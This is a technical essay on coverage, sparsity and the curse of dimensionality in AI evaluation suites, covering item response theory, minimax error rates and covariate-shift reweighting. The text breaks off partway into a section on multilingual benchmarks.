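# Coverage and Data Sparsity in High-Dimensional AI Evaluation Suites

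## What an evaluation suite samples

AI evaluation means giving an AI system tasks, scoring the results, and using the scores to judge how the system will behave once people rely on it. An item is one question, task or scenario together with its scoring rule. A benchmark is a published collection of items, and an evaluation suite is all the items an evaluator runs on a system, often drawn from several benchmarks. Suites have grown large. Announcements of new language models now routinely report scores on 40 or more benchmarks, as Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) note in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*.

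Evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day, according to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025). A suite is therefore a sample, and what anyone can conclude from it depends on what it samples and how. Coverage usually means the share of a stated space of inputs that the suite's items reach, so it is undefined until someone states that space.

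### Tasks, instances and cells

Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, adapts a notation for that space from José Hernández-Orallo. A task $M$ is a function of parameters $x_1, \dots, x_n$, and fixing every parameter produces one instance, $\mu = M(x_1, \dots, x_n)$. In Burden's example of maze-solving, the parameters are the width and height of the maze, the layout of its walls and the position of the goal. One setting of all of them is one maze. Burden assumes that each setting picks out exactly one instance, so if two different mazes share a setting, the list is missing at least one parameter. Completing the list is easy for mazes, but no one has a complete list for a task like "help with this email".

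Separate from the task is a distribution $p_M$ over its instances, which records how often each one turns up or how much the evaluator cares about it. A system $\pi$ facing an instance produces a response $R(\pi, \mu)$, a number such as 1 for success and 0 for failure, or several numbers if the evaluator scores safety alongside success. Many AI systems respond differently on different tries, so Burden defines performance as the expected response on that instance:

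$$\psi(\pi, \mu) = \mathbb{E}[R(\pi, \mu)].$$

If a system solves the same maze on 14 of 20 tries, its estimated performance on that maze is 0.7. Performance in this sense is defined for one system on one instance. Describing performance on the whole task also requires deciding how to combine results across instances.

General-purpose systems make the space very large because users can combine requests at will (Burden's example is solving an equation through poetry in Latin). An assistant's inputs might vary along ten factors: language, topic, type of request, prompt length, number of earlier turns in the conversation, the user's expertise, format of the attached file, tools available, precision of the instructions, and tone. If each factor has only four values, there are $4^{10} = 1{,}048{,}576$ possible combinations, or cells. A suite of 5,000 items covers at most 0.48% of them, and only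 if no two items share a cell. An eleventh factor with four values would quadruple the number of cells. Burden, like most of the field, calls this kind of growth the curse of dimensionality.

The 0.48% figure depends on how the inputs are described as much as on the suite. If four of the ten factors are dropped, $4^6 = 4{,}096$ cells remain, few enough for 5,000 items to reach every one, even though the assistant and the items are unchanged. A cell is also much coarser than an instance. An instance in Burden's sense fixes everything, whereas a cell such as "Hindi, tax law, long prompt, novice user", with the other six factors also specified, still contains many different prompts, so one item is a sample of size one from its cell.

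### An average, a map and a worst case

Evaluators usually want a summary of performance rather than the result on each instance. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 125 papers, sorts the common summaries into aggregates over a set of inputs, such as an average; descriptions of how behaviour changes as the input changes; and extremes, such as the worst case. A suite may have to provide any of these.

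The average and the worst case have simple definitions, which Hernández-Orallo (2014) gives in *AI Evaluation*:

$$\Phi(\pi, M, p) = \sum_{\mu \in M} p(\mu)\, \mathbb{E}[R(\pi, \mu)], \qquad \Phi_{\min}(\pi, M) = \min_{\mu \in M} \mathbb{E}[R(\pi, \mu)].$$

The average depends on the distribution $p$, but the minimum does not. Both formulas require scores on different instances to share a scale. If one instance's score ranges from 0 to 1 and another's from 0 to 10,000, the second dominates the average.

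The summaries can differ widely for the ten-factor assistant. Suppose it succeeds 95% of the time in every cell except those where five of the factors take one particular combination of values, such as a long prompt in Swahili from a novice with a spreadsheet attached and vague instructions. In those cells it succeeds 10% of the time. The other five factors can still vary, so the weak region contains $4^5 = 1{,}024$ cells, or one part in 1,024 of the space. With every cell weighted equally, the average is 94.9%, while the worst case is 10%. A map would show where the weak region is and which factors produce it. But a random sample of 5,000 items would include only about five from that region, and their four or five failures would be mixed with about 250 from the rest of the space.

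How meaningful the average is also depends on its weights. If a quarter of an organisation's requests come from the weak region, the assistant's average for that organisation falls to just under 74%, even though the system is the same.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed questions in the benchmark, while generalized accuracy is performance across the larger population of similar questions from which they are sampled. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, NIST's *New Report* on the work shows pairs of models whose benchmark accuracy may differ significantly while their generalized accuracy does not, because the estimate of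 generalized accuracy has to account for chance in which questions were included. Readers of a score usually infer more than either kind of accuracy. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a chapter of a textbook on AI measurement, gives the example of a model that answered 430 of 500 questions correctly. Reading this as 86% accuracy on similar questions generalizes from a sample to its population. Reading it as "strong reasoning ability" infers a property that no one observes directly, and more questions of the same kind do not justify that inference.

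A map describes performance as a function of the input. For mazes, Burden's version reports the largest maze that the system reliably solves. That figure should stay the same when the mix of test mazes changes, whereas a success rate rises when easy mazes are added. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) is more ambitious. It rates each item's demands on 18 general scales, then produces 18 characteristic curves for each model and derives a profile of 18 abilities from them. According to *ADeLe*, a description of the same method by Microsoft researchers, linking performance to task demands lets the method predict results on new tasks. Such a map estimates performance between tested items by assuming that a model will perform similarly on new items with similar demands. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable when a suite covers less than half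 a percent of the cells.

For the worst case, much turns on which inputs count. Jones and colleagues define the elicitation probability of a query as the chance that one sampled output to it shows a given behaviour, such as usable instructions for making chlorine gas. Their worst-query risk is the largest such probability among the $n$ queries that a system receives in deployment:

$$\max_{i \in [n]} \; p_{\text{ELICIT}}(x_i).$$

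This standard is less strict than Hernández-Orallo's minimum, which covers every instance in $M$, including those that nobody will ever send. It is arguably more useful for deciding whether to release a system, but it assumes that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution. An attacker who adapts to the system's refusals violates that assumption. Evaluators may also want the opposite extreme, the best performance over a set of prompts, to learn whether a model can do something at all.

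### Two kinds of dimension

Writers on evaluation use "high-dimensional" in two different ways. In Burden's usage, the dimensions are the factors of the input, so the ten-factor assistant has a ten-dimensional task space. In the other usage, they are latent dimensions, directions along which models differ. Researchers infer these from the pattern of the models' scores and count them with statistics such as the effective dimension. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026) compares a benchmark score to an X-ray because the score is a one-dimensional projection of whatever makes a model good, just as an X-ray flattens a body.

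The number of ways the inputs vary and the number of latent dimensions along which models differ do not determine each other. If a model that beat another in any of the million cells also beat it in all the others, a single latent dimension would be enough to rank all the models, even though the inputs vary in ten ways. A suite that varies only topic can separate models along several latent dimensions if some are strong in algebra and others in case law. A finding of few latent dimensions describes how models differ on existing items, but it gives no direct information about a cell that has no items.

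### Matrices of results

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, another chapter of the textbook, arranges those items and models in a response matrix $Y$, with a row for each of $N$ models and a column for each of $M$ items (this $M$ is a count, unrelated to Burden's task). The entry $Y_{ij}$ records how model $i$ did on item $j$, usually as 1 or 0 and sometimes as a fraction for partial credit. It is empty if no one ran that model on that item. The matrix for MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice knowledge test, is 48 models by 12,257 items. The one for SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software bugs, is 134 by 500. On SWE-bench, a row stands for a model together with its scaffold, the surrounding program that lets it search files and run tools, so any "ability" inferred from that row partly reflects the scaffold.

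A score matrix is coarser, with whole benchmarks as columns and aggregate scores as entries. Public score matrices are mostly empty. Zeng and Papailiopoulos collected published results for 188 models on 316 benchmarks and found scores for 4,493 of the 59,408 model-benchmark pairs, or 7.6%.

People call both such a table and the ten-factor suite sparse, but for different reasons. A blank entry in the score matrix means that nobody has run the model on an existing benchmark, or nobody has published the result, and money and computing time would fill it in. An empty cell in the factor space has no item, so it has no column in the table, and somebody would have to write an item to fill it. A response matrix with every entry present can therefore come from a suite that misses 99.5% of the cells.

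Missing results in an evaluation matrix are rarely random. For LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems that grows over time, Stanford AIMS Lab reports a matrix of 72 models by 1,055 problems that is 88.8% full. The older models have results for only the first 713 or 880 problems, and older models tend to be weaker, so the pattern of missing results is related to ability. Coverage is also uneven across benchmarks, where Zeng and Papailiopoulos find that results for popular models on popular benchmarks are over-represented.

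### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

A plain percentage treats all items alike, which causes trouble as soon as two models have faced different items. Item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models from educational testing, deals with this by giving each model an ability and each item a difficulty, and predicting the chance of success from the two. The one-parameter version, also called the Rasch model, is

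$$P(Y_{ij} = 1) = \sigma(\theta_i - b_j), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}},$$

where $\theta_i$ is the ability of model $i$ and $b_j$ the difficulty of item $j$. The function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. When ability equals difficulty the chance of success is exactly one half, so the difficulty of an item is the ability at which a model has even odds on it.

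The two-parameter version adds a discrimination $a_j > 0$ for each item:

$$P(Y_{ij} = 1) = \sigma\big(a_j(\theta_i - b_j)\big).$$

Discrimination is the steepness of the change from likely failure to likely success as ability rises. Three items and three models make it concrete:

| | Easy item ($b=0$, $a=1$) | Harder item ($b=1$, $a=1$) | Harder, steep item ($b=1$, $a=3$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with $\theta = 0$ | 50% | 27% | 5% |
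| Model with $\theta = 1$ | 73% | 50% | 50% |
| Model with $\theta = 2$ | 88% | 73% | 95% |

The last two columns have the same difficulty, and the model in the middle row has even odds on both. One result on the steep item is nearly enough to show whether a model is at 0 or at 2, while a result on the shallow item depends much more on luck. But the steep item is useful over a narrower range of ability. Models at 3 and 4 both pass it more than 99% of the time, so it barely separates them, while the shallow item still separates them a little (88% against 95%). This is why adaptive tests choose items whose difficulty is close to a model's estimated ability.

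The same formula works on a score matrix if each benchmark is treated as an item. According to the *Overview* by the research group Epoch AI, its Epoch Capabilities Index combines 41 benchmarks this way to put models on one scale. Models do not all need to have taken the same benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which have the same difficulty, 145.4 on the index, but different slopes. To raise its expected score from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 35 more points of ability on WeirdML, where the slope is 0.08, and about 13 more on ARC-AGI, where it is 0.21.

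The origin and unit of such a scale are conventions. For example, adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty changes no prediction. Epoch AI sets the origin and unit by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Differences between scores are then meaningful, but it makes no sense to call one model "twice as able" as another.

IRT also shows what a plain percentage score assumes. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models* proves that, under the one-parameter model, the number of correct answers holds all the information about ability that the responses contain, so it doesn't matter which items an AI model passed. Under the two-parameter model, each correct answer must be weighted by the item's discrimination. Both versions assume that one number is enough to describe an AI model's ability, and that once ability and difficulty are known, success on one item doesn't help predict success on another.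 An AI model that is strong in mathematics and weak in coding violates the first assumption, and items that share a reading passage can violate the second. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) lists conditions like these as substantive requirements for treating an ability estimate as a measurement that holds across populations. Researchers often loosen the formula to suit the data. For example, *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) fits the one- and two-parameter versions to 53 response matrices, along with a third version that adds a minimum probability of success to account for lucky guesses.

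Here, evaluators infer an item's difficulty from models' answers, and it need not match the label the item's writer gave it. When NIST researchers estimated the difficulty of the GPQA-Diamond questions from the answers of 22 language models, they found only a weak relationship with the writers' ratings. A suite with items labeled evenly from "easy" to "expert" may therefore contain mostly items of medium difficulty for the models tested. An item that no model has attempted has no estimated difficulty.

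## The curse of dimensionality and the questions it affects

Richard Bellman, who founded dynamic programming, coined the phrase "the curse of dimensionality" in the 1950s. *The Curse of Dimensionality* (Ellis, 2024) quotes it from the preface to a 1956 technical report, where Bellman applied it to problems that stop being routine once they have many variables. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Curse of dimension* traces the phrase to his 1957 book on dynamic programming.

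Dynamic programming solves a chain of decisions by working backwards. It computes the best result obtainable from every possible state at the last stage, stores those values in a table, and uses the table to compute the values one stage earlier. This table can become too large to store. Bellman and Dreyfus (1959) explain in *Functional Approximations and Dynamic Programming* that it has $M^N$ entries if $N$ variables describe a state and each takes $M$ values. At 100 values per variable, three variables need a million entries, more than the fast memory of computers at the time could hold, and five variables need ten billion.

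The same arithmetic applies to evaluators who want a complete table of a system's behaviour, with an entry for every kind of input. Burden states that the number of samples needed for a fixed level of coverage rises exponentially with the number of dimensions of the task space. *Position* (2023), which argues that AI evaluators should borrow from psychometrics, the science of testing human abilities, makes the broader claim that the cost of benchmarking itself grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

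Written out in full, the argument runs like this:

1. A system's behaviour depends on many factors of the input.
2. A result on one input is informative only about nearby inputs.
3. Users need to know how the system behaves over the whole space of inputs.
4. So the number of items needed grows exponentially with the number of factors.

If the premises hold, the conclusion follows, and the core of the proof takes only a few lines.

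### A box without an item

Suppose $d$ factors describe an input and each runs from 0 to 1, so that every input is a point in the unit cube $[0,1]^d$. Cutting each side into $m$ equal parts divides the cube into $m^d$ boxes. A suite of $n$ items occupies at most $n$ boxes, so if $n < m^d$, at least one box is empty.

If one system succeeds on every input and another fails on exactly the inputs in a box that contains no test items, their results on all $n$ items are identical. Any rule for turning results into a verdict therefore gives both systems the same verdict, which is wrong about one of them. Ruling out a failure that fills one box takes at least $m^d$ items, one for each box. With 20 factors and two parts per factor, that is $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ items.

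The proof fixes the suite first and then finds a system whose failures the suite misses. It gives no reason to expect real systems to fail in this pattern, and a different suite might catch the same system's failures. But choosing the items at random helps very little here. If a system fails in only one of the 1,048,576 boxes, a random suite of 1,000 items has less than one chance in a thousand of including an item from that box.

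The proof's standard for coverage is lenient, because it counts a box as tested once it contains a single item. That item is only one point in the box, so to conclude anything about the rest, the evaluator has to assume something about how fast behaviour changes between inputs.

### How far one result reaches

The usual minimal assumption is a Lipschitz condition, which limits how steeply the success rate can change. Write $\psi(x)$ for the system's success rate at input $x$. The condition is

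$$|\psi(x) - \psi(y)| \le L \cdot \max_j |x_j - y_j|,$$

so the success rate can change by at most $L$ times the largest change in any one factor. Suppose also that the evaluator runs each item often enough to know its success rate exactly.

With $n = m^d$ items, the evaluator can put one at the centre of every box and predict that the rest of the box behaves like its centre. No point is further than $1/(2m)$ from a centre in any factor, so no prediction is off by more than $L/(2m)$. Since $m = n^{1/d}$, the largest error is

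$$\frac{L}{2}\, n^{-1/d}.$$

No other method can do better with fewer than $m^d$ items, because at least one box is then empty. Two systems could both succeed 50% of the time everywhere outside that box, while inside it one system's success rate rises to $0.5 + L/(2m)$ at the centre and the other's falls to $0.5 - L/(2m)$. Both systems satisfy the Lipschitz condition, and the evaluator cannot distinguish them because they have the same success rate on every item. Their success rates at the centre differ by $L/m$, so any prediction there is wrong by at least $L/(2m)$ for one of them.

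If $L = 2$, the success rate can go from 0 to 1 while one factor crosses half its range, and the error is $n^{-1/d}$. With two factors, a million items form a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 and leave an error of at most 0.001. With 20 factors, the same million items leave an error of 0.50. Guessing 50% for every input without running any tests also can't be wrong by more than 0.50, so in this worst case the million items are no better than guessing.

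Kohler (2013), in *Optimal global rates of convergence for noiseless regression estimation problems*, shows that the error averaged over the whole cube, not just the error in one box, shrinks no faster than $n^{-1/d}$. The proof cuts the cube into at least $2n$ boxes, so that at least half of them are empty, and puts a bump in each box that points up or down at random. The evaluator has no information about the direction of the bump in any empty box, which keeps the average error from shrinking faster. The bound holds even for an evaluator who picks each item based on earlier results. Because it contains a constant that depends on $d$, it limits how fast error can fall as the suite grows but gives no error figure for a particular suite.

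### What smoothness buys

A Lipschitz function can have sharp corners. If the success rate is smoother than that, an evaluator can estimate it more accurately than by copying the nearest result. With two bounded derivatives, for example, straight-line interpolation between neighbouring items has an error proportional to the square of their spacing. In general, if $s$ measures the smoothness (roughly, the number of bounded derivatives), the error is proportional to the spacing to the power $s$. The spacing shrinks as $n^{-1/d}$, so the error shrinks as $n^{-s/d}$, which Kohler proves is the best possible rate without noise.

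Real test results are noisy, since one run gives a pass or a fail and not a success rate. In 1982 Stone, in *Optimal Global Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Regression*, settled the noisy case. The answer comes out of a trade-off. Suppose the evaluator estimates the success rate at a point by averaging the results within a distance $h$ of it, with a suitable local fit. Using points that far away introduces an error of about $h^s$. About $n h^d$ items fall in the neighbourhood, so chance contributes an error of about $1/\sqrt{n h^d}$. A larger $h$ increases the first error and reduces the second. They are equal when $h = n^{-1/(2s+d)}$, and the total error is then about

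$$n^{-s/(2s+d)}.$$

Stone proved that this rate is minimax, meaning that no method has a faster worst-case rate over functions of the given smoothness. The table shows both rates for a million items, with all constants set to 1.

| Smoothness $s$ | 2 factors, no noise | 2 factors, noisy | 20 factors, no noise | 20 factors, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.032 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.000001 | 0.010 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
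| 4 | 0.000000000001 | 0.004 | 0.06 | 0.14 |

The number of items needed depends on the ratio of $d$ to $s$. To reach an error of 0.1 with noisy results, an evaluator needs about $10^{2 + d/s}$ items, which for 20 factors is $10^{22}$ with $s = 1$ but only 1,000 with $s = 20$. In theory, then, smoothness can offset dimension completely, but it's hard to see what would justify assuming 20 bounded derivatives for a language model. Even the Lipschitz condition requires a distance between inputs. Prompt length has an obvious one, but the evaluator has to choose the distance between Hindi and Swahili. An evaluator who doesn't choose one has to go back to counting cells.

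The Encyclopedia of Mathematics points out that a rate alone can't always show whether a problem suffers from the curse, because results of this type contain unknown constants that depend on $d$. It describes one class of functions for which the curse is present even though the exponent of $n$ doesn't involve $d$.

### Averages escape

Many decisions require much less than a complete table. Someone choosing between two assistants for a fixed stream of requests may only want each one's average success rate over that stream. The premise that users need to know the whole space is false for this question.

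Let $p$ be the true average, and suppose the evaluator draws $n$ items independently at random from the stream and runs each once. Before the draw, each result is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, whatever input turns up. Its variance is $p(1-p)$. The mean of $n$ such results has variance $p(1-p)/n$, so its standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the truth, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

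This formula does not include the number of factors. With 1,000 items and $p = 0.5$, the least favourable value, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points whether the inputs vary in two ways or in two thousand, even though those items reach fewer than 0.1% of the boxes in the 20-factor example. With a fixed number of runs, repeating items is a poor way to estimate the average, because a run on a new item is always at least as useful as another run on an old one. Burden recommends repeated runs for a different purpose, which is to get a clear picture of performance on a single item.

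This is consistent with the empty-box proof. The two systems in that proof differ on only one of the $m^d$ boxes, so their averages differ by less than one part in a million, and mistaking one for the other causes almost no error in the estimated average.

The same contrast appears in numerical integration, which amounts to averaging a function over the cube. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, if the method fixes its sample points in advance, the worst-case error over functions with $k$ bounded derivatives falls as $n^{-k/d}$, so the curse applies. If the method draws the points at random, the expected error is at most $n^{-1/2}$ in any dimension. Many other problems that are intractable in the worst case remain so even when the method may use random points. Randomness does help in Bellman's own field, though. *Using Randomization to Break the Curse of Dimensionality* (Rust, 1997)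 proved that random versions of standard algorithms break the curse for one class of decision problems, discrete decision processes.

Breaking the average down by one factor at a time also avoids the curse of dimensionality. If the assistant with ten factors of four values each is tested on 5,000 random items, with every value equally likely, each of the 40 factor values appears in about 1,250 items. The evaluator can then report success rates for Hindi, long prompts and so on, each with a standard error of at most 1.4 percentage points. Every item contributes to ten of these averages. Breakdowns by combinations of factors need more items as more factors are combined, though pairs are still feasible.

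The formula assumes random draws from the distribution the user cares about, which benchmarks rarely supply. Burden gives the example of HELM, a large suite of benchmarks for language models. In the version Burden examined, the only dataset for sentiment analysis consisted of film reviews in English, and both datasets for summarisation consisted of news articles. Thousands of film reviews give a very precise estimate of a model's average score on film reviews, but they aren't a random sample of the texts whose sentiment somebody might want to know. The small standard error therefore doesn't apply to customer complaints or clinical notes.

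### Carrying an average to new users

The curse comes back when an evaluator wants to reuse old results for a different population of inputs. Suppose the items came from a distribution $q_{\text{test}}$, and a hospital wants to know the success rate on its own requests, which follow $q_{\text{use}}$. Statisticians call this covariate shift: the mix of inputs changes while the system's behaviour on each input stays the same. The standard remedy is to weight each result by the density ratio

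$$w(x) = \frac{q_{\text{use}}(x)}{q_{\text{test}}(x)},$$

so that inputs common at the hospital but rare in the suite count for more. The weighted average then estimates the hospital's success rate. As *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2020) sets out, the method requires that the suite's distribution reach every kind of input that occurs in the new one. No weighting of film reviews will produce a clinical note.

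Even when that condition holds, uneven weights waste items. If the results all have variance $\sigma^2$ regardless of their weights, the weighted average of $n$ results has variance $\sigma^2 \sum w_i^2 / (\sum w_i)^2$. A plain average of $n_{\text{eff}}$ results has variance $\sigma^2 / n_{\text{eff}}$. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size, the number of unweighted items that would be equally informative:

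$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{(\sum w_i)^2}{\sum w_i^2} \approx \frac{n}{\mathbb{E}[w^2]}.$$

The approximation holds because the weights average 1 over the test distribution. The second moment of the weights, $\mathbb{E}[w^2]$, equals 1 when the two distributions are the same and grows as they move apart. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) proves the same link between a large second moment and a small effective sample, and uses it to justify penalising large weights when a neural network has to learn the ratio from data.

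Dimension enters through multiplication. Let one factor be prompt length, and suppose half the suite's prompts are long while three quarters of the hospital's are. Long prompts get a weight of $0.75/0.5 = 1.5$ and short ones $0.25/0.5 = 0.5$, so the second moment is $(1.5^2 + 0.5^2)/2 = 1.25$. For this factor alone, 1,000 items are worth 800, a modest loss. Now suppose 20 factors all shift by that much and vary independently of one another. The weights multiply, and so do their second moments:

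$$1.25^{20} \approx 87, \qquad n_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{1000}{87} \approx 12.$$

The standard error at $p = 0.5$ rises from 1.6 points to about 15 because a small fraction of the items carries most of the weight. Only about 21 of the 1,000 items are expected to match the hospital's more common value on 15 or more factors, and those 21 would carry about 62% of the total weight.

This loss is easy to overlook because none of the 20 factors moved very far. Matching the precision of 1,000 fresh items would take about 87,000 old ones, and each further factor that shifts as much would raise that number by another 25%. But 1,000 items drawn from the hospital's own requests would restore the 1.6-point precision, so this exponential growth affects only evaluators who have to reuse old results.

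Knowing which factors matter also reduces the loss, because the evaluator can leave factors that have no effect on success out of the weights. If only four of the 20 shifted factors have any effect, weighting on those four gives the 1,000 items an effective sample size of about 410. *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* recommends selecting features before reweighting for this reason. The evaluator needs evidence that the other 16 factors have no effect before leaving them out.

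### Assumptions that defeat the exponential

Some questions, such as where a system is weak, require knowing its performance across the whole input space. The number of tests needed to answer them grows exponentially with the number of factors unless only a few factors matter or a result on one input carries information about distant ones.

Sparsity is less of a problem when only a few factors affect success. If three of the ten four-valued factors determine it, only 64 cells matter instead of about a million, and 5,000 items average about 78 per cell. Similarly, the Encyclopedia of Mathematics reports that many high-dimensional problems become tractable when some variables matter more than others and the importance of the rest falls off suitably.

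To support this assumption, an evaluator would have to hold the three factors fixed, vary the other seven widely and at the same time, and find that the results change no more than chance allows. Varying one factor at a time would miss the problem in the earlier example, where an assistant fails only when five factors take one particular combination of values. Changing any one of the five in an ordinary prompt has no effect, so the evaluator would dismiss all five as irrelevant.

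The relevant factor may also be missing from the list. Burden imagines a system with no skill at sentiment analysis that recognises which film a review is about, looks up the film's average rating online, and answers accordingly. It might score well on film reviews, but its success would depend on whether the text names a film with a public rating, and hardly anybody would think to list that as a factor in sentiment analysis.

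Suppose ten factors with four values each have additive effects, meaning that each factor raises or lowers the success rate by an amount that doesn't depend on the others. Then 31 numbers, one baseline plus three differences for each factor, describe all 1,048,576 cells. Each item helps estimate the effect of every value it contains, and that effect also applies in cells that differ from the item on every other factor.

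Bellman and Dreyfus used a less drastic version of this idea against the original curse. Instead of a table, they stored the coefficients of a polynomial, which lets variables interact, but only up to a limited degree. For five variables, a polynomial of degree five has 252 coefficients, while the table has $10^{10}$ entries. They checked the method on a problem with one variable, where they could still compute the table, and the polynomial came within 0.014 of it at all seven points they compared. With five variables, they would have had no table to check against, and an evaluator with ten factors has the same problem.

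The natural way to test additivity is to check whether the 31 numbers predict results in cells that were not used to fit them, but this check can miss a small region where the additive model is very inaccurate. For the assistant that breaks down where five factors combine badly, the best additive fit to the complete table predicts a success rate of about 94% inside the weak region, where the true rate is 10%. That region is 1/1,024 of the space, so a check on 1,000 random new cells would include about one cell from it, and the additive model would look excellent.

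In the one-parameter IRT model, a single latent ability determines a system's chance of success on every item of known difficulty. A thousand items with difficulty close to the system's ability are enough to estimate that ability with a standard error of about 0.063. The resulting standard error in the predicted success rate on any other item is at most about 1.6 percentage points. Estimating success rates across all inputs therefore takes about as many results as estimating the average, because each result provides information about every input.

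Predicting a system's results on items that nobody has run requires knowing how difficult those items are, and it assumes that one ability is enough to explain performance. Burden raises doubts about the difficulty estimates. Psychometricians infer difficulty from a large and fairly stable population of people, whereas AI systems are few and change constantly, so the estimates may go out of date quickly. A single difficulty per item also can't represent an item that is hard for one system and easy for another. Supporting the assumption that one ability is enough would require predicting results on kinds of items left out of the fitting, and not just counting the latent dimensions in existing scores.

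*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* shows how quickly the problem returns when one ability isn't enough. Its 18 demand scales, each with whole-number levels from 0 to 5, allow about $10^{14}$ combinations. The paper notes that some combinations seem to be rare in practice, which would make it hard to populate the space densely. The method therefore draws a separate curve for each demand instead of a single surface over all of them, and each curve uses only the items in which its demand dominates. Ideally, every other demand would be zero in those items, but that restriction would discard most of the data. The separate curves need fewer items than a full surface, but they don't describe how two demands interact when both are high.

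Few studies directly measure how far results carry from one kind of input to another. *PotARCin* (2026) does this with ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, in which the solver has to work out an abstract rule from a few examples. It tested models on using the same inferred rule in five formats. Models passed all five 7.4 to 18.5 percentage points more often than they would have if the passes were independent, because easy puzzles tend to be easy in every format. Success in one format is therefore evidence about the others, as a latent model would predict.

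In repeated trials on 20 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had initially passed in all five formats, trying each format once exposed at least one failure in 25.5% of trials, while trying a single format five times exposed one in 20.2%. The difference is small and uncertain (the 95% interval runs from 1.0 to 10.5 percentage points), and it comes from one model on puzzles it was already good at. It suggests that varying the input finds some failures that repetition misses, but that repetition finds most of the failures that can be found at this scale.

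An evaluator can check all three structural assumptions on average but not in every cell. By testing a model's predictions on random new inputs, the evaluator can estimate their average accuracy with a precision that does not depend on the number of dimensions. Checking the predictions in every cell would require items in every cell, and some cells have none. A system that follows the additive or latent model everywhere except in one cell gives the same results as a system that follows it everywhere, unless an item falls in that cell.

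### Burden's claim

Burden's claim is true of coverage almost by definition. If coverage means the share of cells that the items reach, then covering 1% of the cells takes about 10,500 items with ten four-valued factors and about 11 billion with 20. The claim also holds for safety, the use Burden has most in mind. Burden wants evaluation to guarantee a minimum level of performance and observes that nobody can know in advance whether a new point in the task space will produce an unsafe response. Such a guarantee has to cover the whole space, and without some structural assumption the exponential bound applies in full.

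The claim doesn't apply to every question an evaluator might ask, and the broader wording in *Position* overstates it. The number of samples needed to estimate an average over a fixed distribution to a given precision doesn't grow with the number of dimensions. Burden separately objects that averages destroy the information an evaluator would need to understand a system or predict its results on new instances, and this objection holds however precise the average is.

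Burden also does not think that evaluators have to fill the space. A dataset with every instance a system might meet would be a "benchmark of Babel", after Borges's story of a library that holds every possible book, and Burden argues that a good account of a system's capabilities would make it unnecessary. If evaluators knew which features of an instance cause success or failure, they could predict results on untried instances. Burden is therefore rejecting the premise that a result is informative only about nearby inputs. Whether evaluators can justify rejecting it depends on evidence about particular systems, and Burden judges that existing benchmarks offer little such evidence, because few vary their items systematically enough to show what a system's success depends on.

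## Covering combinations of factors

No suite can reach all 1,048,576 cells of the ten-factor assistant, but an evaluator can instead require every combination of values for any two factors, or any three, to appear somewhere in the suite. This makes sense if each failure depends on only a few factors. If the assistant breaks down whenever a long prompt is in Swahili, a single long Swahili prompt can expose the problem, whatever the values of the other eight factors.

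### Counting combinations

Suppose an input has $k$ factors with $v$ values each. A t-way combination fixes the values of $t$ factors and leaves the rest open, so "long prompt in Swahili" is a 2-way combination. The number of t-way combinations is

$$\binom{k}{t} v^t,$$

because there are $\binom{k}{t}$ ways to choose the factors and $v^t$ ways to set them. The t-way coverage of a suite is the share of these combinations that appear in at least one item. With $t = 1$ this is coverage of single categories, and with $t = k$ it is the share of cells.

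A suite's coverage can vary greatly with $t$. A suite could have just four items, where the first has the first value of every factor, the second has the second value, and so on. Every language, topic and prompt length in the example occurs in one of them, so 1-way coverage is 100%. But each item contains only 45 pairs of values, so the four items cover 180 of the example's 720 pairs, and 2-way coverage is 25%. The table compares these four items with 5,000 items whose values are drawn at random, independently for each factor.

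| $t$ | Combinations | Covered by the four items | Covered by 5,000 random items (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 720 | 25% | 100% |
| 3 | 7,680 | 6.3% | 100% |
| 4 | 53,760 | 1.6% | 100% |
| 5 | 258,048 | 0.4% | 99.2% |
| 6 | 860,160 | 0.1% | 70.5% |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 0.0004% | 0.5% |

The random suite covers practically every combination of four factors, even though it misses 99.5% of the cells. That result depends on drawing each factor's value independently. Evaluators more often assemble a suite from existing datasets, in which some values nearly always occur together, so even pairs of values can be missing.

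### Many languages, few combinations

Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues (2026), for example, surveyed 51 multilingual benchmarks made up of 242 datasets in *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World*. They used a language model to extract the details of each dataset from its paper, then checked the results by hand. The datasets include 219 languages, and the survey groups their tasks into 15 categories, such as translation, coding and safety. Coverage looks good when each factor is counted separately.

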